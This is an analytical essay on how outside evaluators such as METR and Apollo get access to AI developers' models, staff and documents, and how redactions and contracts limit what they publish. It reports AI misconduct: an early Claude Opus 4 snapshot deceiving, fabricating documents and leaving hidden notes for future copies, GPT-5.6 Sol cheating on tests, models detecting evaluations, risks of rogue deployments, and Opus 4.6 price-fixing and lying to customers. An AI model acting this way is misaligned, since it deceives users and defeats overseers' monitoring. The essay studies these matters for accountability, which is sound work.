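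Access to a model's chain of thought can change how evaluators interpret a good result. METR and Apollo have used it in their evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. In one test, the model answered every question correctly with and without this threat, so it apparently wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of the runs with the threat, and none of those without it, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. Apollo could not have found these signs from the answers alone.

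Some evaluators can also work on the model's internals. If they can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, they can estimate how likely an answer is without sampling repeatedly. If they can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), they may bring out abilities that prompts do not. This matters most for models that users can also retrain. Charnock and colleagues use the term "white-box access" for cases where evaluators can read and alter the model's internal activity, for example to look for signs of lying. In some of the studies they cite, such methods uncovered dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing had missed.

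Evaluators learn little about the company from any of this, so access to documents and staff matters. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. SecureBio's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report took two months, during which Anthropic supplied 110 pages of extra material and answered more than 70 follow-up questions.

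*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what private documents can add. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of a speed-up factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

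An evaluator who reads only what the company hands over can miss a problem that nobody thought to write down or ask about. The fullest access therefore means working inside the company with roughly an employee's permissions, so that the evaluator can follow up a chance remark or look through records without submitting questions first.

### How shallow access produces wrong answers

A false negative is a dangerous ability that the evaluator fails to find. Causes include refusals and small token budgets. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million, the models' performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the largest budget, so even that test did not show the full extent of the models' ability.

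The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, can have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's own simulated attacks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. An evaluator without this feature would have measured a weaker attacker than a well-equipped criminal might use.

Shallow access can also lead an evaluator to overestimate the danger. METR's first calculation for GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. An evaluator that could see only final scores, or had no time to read the transcripts, would have published the higher figure.

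OpenAI now gives evaluators advice on getting the most out of its models and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding software. This is reasonable, because customers use Codex and a crude test set-up would understate the danger. But it also gives OpenAI some influence over how outsiders test its models, so evaluators need enough time to try other set-ups.

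### One week to test a model

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found in Anthropic's published reports that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5 in 2026, and Irregular has typically had two or three days to run its simulations.

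A week is usually enough to run existing tests and look for obvious weaknesses, but rarely enough to design a new test, build a good harness or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. Evaluators with so little time have to rely on tests they already have, which may be too easy for the new model, as METR found with Mythos 5.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, which is more often than Irregular's simulations went wrong, an evaluator with time for 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 runs, and someone would still have to notice the misbehaviour among them.

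Developers can fairly object to longer windows because the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator ends up testing a version nobody will release. Starting the window only once the model is finished would avoid this but delay the release. A developer could reduce both problems by letting evaluators prepare their tests on checkpoints during training and reserving the last week for confirming the results on the final model.

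### What happens before the final version

Even an unhurried test of the finished model comes too late to prevent some harms. Developers use new models internally to write code, run experiments and monitor other models, sometimes well before customers can use them. A model could sabotage research during this period, before an outsider tested it. Thieves could also steal the model before anyone had decided whether it was safe to release.

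Training can also change what a test can detect. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that a later model might seem well behaved only because it had learned to evade the monitors. That risk is a reason to give evaluators access earlier. An evaluator who had seen a model lie during training, and who knew how the developer had responded, would at least know what to look for.

METR's Frontier Risk Report offers some evidence that internal use deserves this attention. METR concluded that agents inside the participating companies in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside their developer's control. The agents could not yet make these deployments highly robust, but METR expected that to change within months. A report on one finished model would probably not have addressed this risk, because it depends on the company's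 security and monitoring as well as the model.

The attack on Hugging Face also grew out of OpenAI's internal work. METR reported that two of its employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI afterwards, focusing mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. They could reconstruct what the agents had done, but nobody had asked them to monitor the agents at the time.

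Evaluators can learn about ordinary use after release without seeing anyone's private conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which METR studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude Code, while Stanford and Oxford research groups studied similar numbers from Claude's chat service. The researchers received only aggregate findings, not raw transcripts. This protects users, but the researchers depend on Anthropic's tools and cannot read a puzzling case themselves. The samples left out business customers, whose agents may well have more power to cause damage.

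### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic became the first developer to give METR something close to employee access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), sets out the terms. The six METR employees get equipment, workspace, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can see how Anthropic trains its models and how its safeguards work. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

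Anthropic withholds a few categories of information from METR, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It argues that architecture usually matters little to risk and that a leak would do a lot of damage, since METR also works with competitors. This is mostly convincing, but a new architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make the chain of thought much less useful to evaluators. Anthropic says it will share such details when they are highly relevant, but one of its own staff has to approve this, and METR might not know there was anything to ask for.

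The six evaluators work under an enforceable contract, separately from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The separation reduces the risk of leaks but makes it harder for METR to compare companies, because the people who understand Anthropic best cannot freely discuss what they see with colleagues who know OpenAI.

Amodei had promised evaluators "ongoing" access in September, and 春夏冬's account of the terms mentions no end date. Anthropic also described three levels of access and placed METR at the highest, where it can publish without the company's approval, subject to some redactions. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow investigation and must approve the report. The company hopes eventually to have several evaluators at METR's level.

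The other evaluators Anthropic named have less access for now. SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider a broader arrangement afterward. Accenture was at an early stage, and talks with Hugging Face and several other organizations had only begun. SecureBio's knowledge of biology would be hard to replace with a larger METR team, so it would be a pity if only METR continued to have the highest level of access.

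OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September that the company would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and thought their investigations valuable, but he thought the programme fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the programme fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The placements are also temporary, lasting four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce.

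Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote that the exercise gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. An assessment once or twice a year can reveal a lot about a company, but the company may behave better than usual during the few weeks that evaluators are there.

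### Developers' reasons for caution

Developers worry most about leaks. The probabilities behind a model's answers can help a competitor work out the model's size and design, and a list of ways around its safeguards would be useful to criminals. An evaluator may also pass on know-how without meaning to, because what it learned at one company shapes the questions it asks at another.

METR has fairly elaborate precautions against accidental disclosures. When a developer gives it a non-public model, staff refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also tells staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer is close to a given ability,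 except in official communications. These restrictions also limit what a worried employee can say in public.

Despite these precautions, METR had two security incidents, which it disclosed in August (METR, 2026). In one of them, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, where a faulty app silently turned off the login check. An attacker asked an agent for the key to METR's account for public models and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

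METR failed to notice partly because it often runs very large evaluations and received no bill for the usage. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the attacker did not get access to any unreleased models. The incident gives a rough idea of how generous the developer's free credits were, since $600,000 worth could be used in three weeks without anyone at METR noticing.

The May incident is more worrying for developers. Attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a route to a database that contained some data from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers tried the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw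 or reached any non-public data.

METR had shut down nearly all its public services after a tip-off about the attackers, then restored the faulty one a few days later without noticing the bug. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and increased its monitoring. As far as METR knows, no developer's secrets leaked in either incident. But attackers targeted a small nonprofit, apparently because of what developers might have given it, and developers are right to take that into account.

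Embedding may reduce this risk, because evaluators who work on Anthropic's computers have less reason to copy sensitive material to METR's. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures for outside testers, such as letting them examine a model through a controlled interface while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

Staff time is a more ordinary constraint. Somebody at Anthropic had to answer SecureBio's 70 questions, and the people who know the answers are often the same people preparing the next release. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated contact at the developer and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch. These would help, but deeper access will always take some time that a developer would rather spend on its models.

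### Access as leverage

Legitimate reasons for limiting access can also serve as excuses. A developer that disliked an evaluator's last report could cite security or a busy release schedule and offer a shorter window next time, and the evaluator would struggle to prove that the explanation was false. Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has applies to nearly every arrangement described here.

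There is no well-documented case of a developer cutting off an evaluator in retaliation for a critical report. Developers have refused or restricted access for other stated reasons, or without giving any. Anthropic did not give even a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Apollo has complained about the limits on its work at OpenAI. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes how outside testing later restarted with new security requirements. Stopping was responsible, but it also shows how quickly a developer can halt a whole category of outside work.

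METR, however, has criticized developers publicly and still been given access. In March 2026 it reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and by October it had staff inside the company. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced that arrangement, METR published a review arguing that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. METR also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and less than a month later it was among OpenAI's embedded assessors.

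This is decent evidence that developers will tolerate technical criticism, some of which helps them fix their systems. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a finding that might stop a profitable release, because none of these reports stopped one. The best-known evaluators are also the ones developers kept inviting back. An organization that lost access early might have closed or moved on to other work, and few people would have heard why.

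The threat of losing access is less serious for an evaluator that works with several developers. If Google refused to work with METR, METR could continue with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and it would lose no fees because it charges none. Google's absence from the next Frontier Risk Report would also embarrass it if its competitors had all taken part. Apollo would be in a harder position because it could also lose a paying client.

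For the public, though, evaluators' access to three developers' models doesn't make up for a fourth developer's refusal. However thoroughly METR studied Claude, it would still know very little about an unreleased Gemini model. Losing access can also make earlier work harder to check. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said, according to EconoTimes, that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, and an evaluator that loses access usually can't keep a copy of them.

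An evaluator also could not count on competition between developers to protect its access if several of them objected to the same finding. OpenAI's rivals may welcome a report that criticizes only OpenAI, but none of them would welcome a report concluding that all frontier models are too dangerous to release.

An evaluator with embedded staff has more to lose if a developer ends its access, because embedding takes longer to replace. METR is small, and the six people at Anthropic will spend months learning systems that exist nowhere else, so much of their knowledge would be of little use at another company. METR might therefore hesitate to risk the arrangement over a finding it considered minor, even if nobody at Anthropic had threatened anything.

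Outsiders may also have trouble telling when a developer has withdrawn access. METR's confidentiality policy warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because outsiders could then work out what they do have. The rule makes sense for security, but it would also help a developer hide that it had left METR out of its next release. Anthropic's October terms partly address this by letting METR state publicly what level of access and information it received.

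## Confidentiality, redaction and the right to publish

An evaluator that wants inside access must sign a contract limiting what it can say afterwards. METR has worked under several versions of this contract since 2023. The strictest version barred it from telling the public anything without permission. The most recent allowed the developer to remove facts from METR's report but not to stop METR from publishing its main conclusions.

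### What the clauses do

The basic document is a non-disclosure agreement, in which the evaluator promises to keep the developer's confidential information secret. The definition of "confidential information" can be broad. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, it includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. If an evaluator found that an unreleased model could plan a serious cyberattack, that finding would be confidential, and the evaluator would need written permission to tell anyone.

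Releasing the model only partly solves this. The excerpts treat each version and snapshot of a model separately, and evaluators often test versions that never reach the public, such as those without safeguards. Results from those versions could stay confidential long after customers start using the released model.

The excerpts also contain exceptions to confidentiality. One ends it after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. Another lets the evaluator disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as it tries to limit the disclosure, so a court could obtain a finding that the evaluator could not disclose voluntarily. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one agreement, so a particular evaluator may have better or worse terms.

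A developer usually also reads the evaluator's report before publication. In a pure accuracy review, the developer points out mistakes and the evaluator decides what to change. This can improve both sides' work. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. The lists differ partly because METR added new issues and partly because Anthropic fixed problems in its own report. It helped that METR published both counts, because anyone who read only the final list would underestimate how many faults METR had found.

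A redaction right lets the developer remove non-public information from the evaluator's text, while a publication veto lets it block the text entirely. A redaction right can have a similar effect to a veto if it covers anything based on non-public information, because the developer can then remove conclusions that depend on that information, as OpenAI could have done with the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. A veto can also encourage evaluators to censor themselves, even if the developer never uses it.

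Two less familiar terms affect whether readers know that anything is missing. One is the right to disclose redactions, without which a report can look complete even after its best evidence has been removed. The other is silent withdrawal, which lets a company leave an assessment without outsiders learning that it took part.

None of these terms covers what a developer leaves out of its own documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) noted that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarized, so the public could not see the underlying evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

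### METR's terms since 2023

METR did its early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It does not count these pilots as audits. It had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release.

By August 2025, METR could publish a full report on GPT-5, though OpenAI reviewed and approved it first. The report described this review in a "Note on independence". In a forum comment, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the public version omitted details of a checklist of assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that the redactions had not changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

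Two months later, Anthropic asked METR to judge redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the removed material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and reasonable. They covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filtered its training data, and the public version marked each one where it occurred. METR asked for a summary of the hidden evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The estimate stayed secret, but readers learned what kind of evidence METR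 had relied on. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions.

This is a good way to handle redactions because someone outside the company reads the redacted passages and tells the public whether they matter. Anthropic repeated part of the process in March 2026 by giving METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

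| Date | METR's work | What the developer could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | Keep all findings secret | Nothing without permission |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 report | Review and approve the text | Its conclusions, with a note on independence |
| October 2025 | Review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Redact its own report | Whether those redactions were justified and important |
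| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Redact or anonymize its own information, or leave silently; no approval of the public text | Its conclusions, and any redactions it considered highly relevant |
| 14 October 2026 | METR's published principles | Redact non-public information | Whether the developer redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| 20 October 2026 | Review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had a veto and made no redactions |
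| 5 November 2026 | Assessment of faster AI research at Anthropic | Redact non-public information, but not block publication | Its main conclusions, and which important evidence it could not discuss |

The terms have improved since 2023, but not steadily. The veto of 20 October came five months after four companies had accepted a report they could not block, and six days after METR published its principles. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangement for evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future. Their review was also fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report.

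Anthropic did not use its veto. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company, including to their methods, but kept all their conclusions. The veto evidently did not deter them from criticizing Anthropic's argument for why its risk was low. But if they had found something much worse, Anthropic could still have used the veto, and readers might have seen no review at all. METR can hold two contracts with the same company at once, so readers have to check the terms of each report separately.

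### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had unusual freedom over the final text of the Frontier Risk Report. It first collected models and confidential information from the four companies. It then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report last, including its conclusion about small rogue deployments.

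METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and told them it was not asking for their approval. It did make minor edits for accuracy and add some information they suggested. Under earlier arrangements, a company that disliked a conclusion could refuse to approve the report, whereas here it could only try to persuade METR that the conclusion was wrong.

The companies had most of their power earlier in the process. Any of them could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Before giving that approval, a company had already shown METR its models and could see what METR was likely to say. A company with an embarrassing private report could have withdrawn, and readers would not know if a fifth company had done so.

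This creates a selection problem. If five companies join an assessment and the one with the worst results leaves, the public report on the other four could be entirely accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is. There is no sign that this happened, but the fact that all four named companies stayed is less reassuring because METR could not have named one that left.

The exit option also gave the companies bargaining power. A company could have asked METR to drop a fact while mentioning that it was reconsidering its participation. METR does not describe any such threat, and perhaps nobody needed to make one. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced both the exit option and smaller decisions, including which redactions it contested, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting.

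METR also decided for itself which redactions to mention, noting one only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not list several interesting details that the companies removed, although these supported its main claims. Its general statement that nothing else important was missing is therefore a judgment about importance and does not mean that the evidence was nearly complete.

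METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful writer drops weak and irrelevant claims, but METR may have applied the test more strictly to criticism than to praise. If it cut doubtful criticisms and kept equally doubtful compliments, the report would favour the companies even though each cut was reasonable. METR does not say how it treated doubtful compliments.

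METR also tried to avoid obvious comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for competitors to take part in the same exercise. But it removed one of the main benefits of assessing them together, since a customer or lawmaker could not easily tell which company most needed to improve. A company whose results are anonymous also faces less public pressure to improve.

METR stood by its conclusions and described the exercise as a pilot not designed to provide robust accountability. It had to make concessions to get four rival companies to open their internal systems, and stricter terms might have meant no report at all. Even so, the term most worth removing next time is the one that let companies withdraw without public notice. METR could let companies leave at any time but reserve the right to publish their names and the stage at which they left, without revealing anything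 they had shared.

### The redacted assessment of November 2026

By November, redaction had replaced permission to publish as the difficulty. After METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR could tell readers that this had happened and which findings it affected. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. In a companion review of a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, published the same day under the same redaction terms, METR could describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

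Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

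This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. METR was studying whether AI research was speeding up dangerously, and a detailed account of what had worked at Anthropic could have helped competitors speed up their own research. A company that wanted to slow the industry down would have good reason to keep such an account private.

The same redactions would also protect Anthropic's lead. Outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular case, because a fact that would help a rival catch up is usually both dangerous to publish and commercially valuable. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, whereas in the 2025 sabotage review it had explicitly judged the redactions and found them reasonable. If METR had judged each redaction in November, readers would have learned much more than they did from Anthropic's own explanation.

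In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators with deep access would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risks that the company could not fully document in public. The November assessment contained the conclusions but only part of the evidence. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of this speed-up.

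### What readers can infer when the evidence is missing

A conclusion without its evidence still has some value, but how much depends on how often the evaluator is right and in which direction it tends to err.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's models pose a serious risk. When the risk is low, the evaluator reports a low risk 90% of the time. When the risk is serious, it still reports a low risk 40% of the time, because it misses things or softens its language to protect its relationship with the company. The reader should then put the chance of a serious risk at about 31% after a reassuring report and about 86% after an alarming one. The alarming report changes the reader's estimate far more because the evaluator had less reason to write it.

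Readers who can't see the evidence can't check whether this report is mistaken, so they have to depend on the evaluator's general reliability, which nobody has measured. METR itself wrote that the November redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

It is unclear whether Anthropic would have wanted to suppress the November finding. The finding was embarrassing because METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Anthropic's decision to allow publication therefore doesn't show that the finding is true.

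Anthropic knows what the hidden evidence contains and could have objected if METR had badly misdescribed it. Instead, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This makes an error that hurt Anthropic less likely, but the company would have had less reason to correct an error that helped it.

METR's team did not fully agree on the size of the speed-up, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Even if Anthropic released everything, informed people would probably still disagree about how large the speed-up was.

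The evidence that remains can also mislead. METR's published analysis of benchmark scores gives a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. METR based its estimate of "about twice" on this analysis together with internal data and staff interviews, so a reader who sees only the published range might wrongly conclude that the estimate had no good basis. Anthropic chose which parts to remove, so the public part is not a fair sample of the whole. Readers who trust METR's competence should give more weight to its overall conclusion than to their own reading of the public evidence, but that evidence gives anyone who doesn't trust METR very little basis for judging the estimate.

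Hidden evidence is a bigger problem for other researchers than for ordinary readers. Cotra argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. A researcher who thinks METR weighed two kinds of evidence wrongly cannot redo the calculation, and another evaluator cannot apply the same method to Google and compare the results. METR might repeat a mistake for years because nobody outside could find it.

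Setting expiry dates for the redactions would help with this. One of the OpenAI excerpts already releases most information after two years, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, and much of what Anthropic removed might qualify. Anthropic and METR could instead agree on a date for each redaction, based on how long the information would help a competitor. The disclosures would come too late to influence decisions made in 2026, but researchers could check whether METR had read the evidence correctly, and the public would gradually learn how far to trust its later redacted reports.

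### Whether staff can talk to evaluators

An evaluator with excellent contractual publication rights can still have little to publish if employees are afraid to talk to it. This became a public dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers after an internal investigation, and that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded publicly.

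OpenAI said the investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information was involved or which rules the researchers had broken.

The researchers give a different account. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes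 that the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts conflict about motive, but both could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to METR can still tell METR something that the job doesn't cover. An evaluator's non-disclosure agreement doesn't determine whether the employee was allowed to share the information, because it governs what the evaluator may do with it. The employee's contract and the company's policies govern what the employee may share. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI had a legitimate complaint or applied a vague rule harshly to people who had helped an investigation into its own failure.

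EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. That question matters even if OpenAI was entirely justified in firing all three. Other employees know that three colleagues were fired, and that one says he was fired over how he spoke to METR. If they don't know exactly what he did wrong, their safest course is to tell METR as little as possible. In their letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

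An evaluator would find it hard to detect this kind of silence. An employee worried about losing their job can answer every question truthfully and not mention what METR failed to ask about. METR already treats employees' willingness to speak as evidence. During its 2025 review of the sabotage report, it asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. A "no" would be reassuring only if employees felt able to blow the whistle.

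OpenAI kept working with METR and in November made it one of its embedded assessors, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not object to outside scrutiny as such. But an embedded assessor depends even more on casual conversations with staff than an evaluator who sends written questions. OpenAI could publish the rules for talking to evaluators, which would reduce the uncertainty without revealing any secrets from the investigation. Those rules should state what staff may share without asking, whom to ask about the rest, and that nobody will lose their job for an honest mistake in answering an approved evaluator's questions.

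## What evaluators have said publicly about the companies they test

Within these limits, outside evaluators have published a fair amount of criticism. Most of the detailed criticism concerns Anthropic, which has repeatedly let METR review its written risk arguments and has published evaluators' unwelcome findings in its system cards. Companies that never invite reviewers give outsiders much less to criticize, so the concentration of criticism on Anthropic does not mean its models are the most dangerous.

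### Warnings about thin evidence

Evaluators most often complain that they lacked the time, access or information to be sure of their results. METR attached such caveats to its results for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It found no attempts to sabotage safety research, but warned that the model might attempt sabotage extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

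An evaluator can draw firmer conclusions when a developer supplies more information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 a big step forward. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Less than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not robustly measure the model's time horizon.

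Caveats like these are fairly easy for a developer to publish because they contain no accusations against it. As far as outsiders know, METR's doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 did not delay either release.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo was much more direct in 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic had hired Apollo to test the snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes doubled down when questioned. In some runs, the snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading computer worms.

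Apollo objected to how readily the snapshot deceived people when deception was useful, but did not think the model could cause a catastrophe. Apollo wrote that these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier versions of Claude.

Anthropic published the advice in its system card for the Claude 4 models and replied to it there. The company had mostly seen the same behaviour in its own tests. It thought the main cause was the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions that a business gives a model. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its scenarios, and used implausible company names such as "SocialMedia Co." in some. Anthropic still called the increase in deception since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

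While looking into the problem, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. After it made several changes to the training, the model very rarely followed such instructions. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but it inferred from similar scenarios of its own that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other deployed models.

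A contributor to the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such a warning and didn't bring Apollo back for the final version. The criticism is fair, since the tests already existed and Apollo could probably have repeated them quickly. The same contributor considered Anthropic's competitors far worse, because they neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions.

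It is hard to tell how much effect Apollo's advice had. Anthropic fixed the behaviour before release, but it had found the problem independently and might have fixed it anyway.

### The assessment Apollo declined to give

Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Apollo's preliminary tests revealed no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial, time-consuming new experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo co-wrote a summary, published by Anthropic, advising readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

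Apollo could have reported a clean preliminary result, which a client would probably have preferred. The essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* says Anthropic buried the outcome as a procedural footnote when it should have treated it as an alarm. "Buried" is a bit unfair, because Anthropic gave the matter its own section in the system card and admitted that the testing was inconclusive. But Anthropic released the model without waiting for the experiments Apollo needed.

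The UK institute's results for the same model suggest that Apollo was right to be cautious. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the testers asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, more often than the earlier models (62% and 72%). Counting only the model's remarks would have suggested that evaluation awareness had fallen.

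Andon Labs found another problem with Opus 4.6 in a test of business skill, in which models run a simulated vending-machine company. Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. Anthropic reported this and advised developers to be careful about telling the model to maximize a single measure of success. Andon Labs also published its own account, which METR then used as evidence in a review of Anthropic. METR might not have learned of the behaviour if Andon Labs had told only its client.

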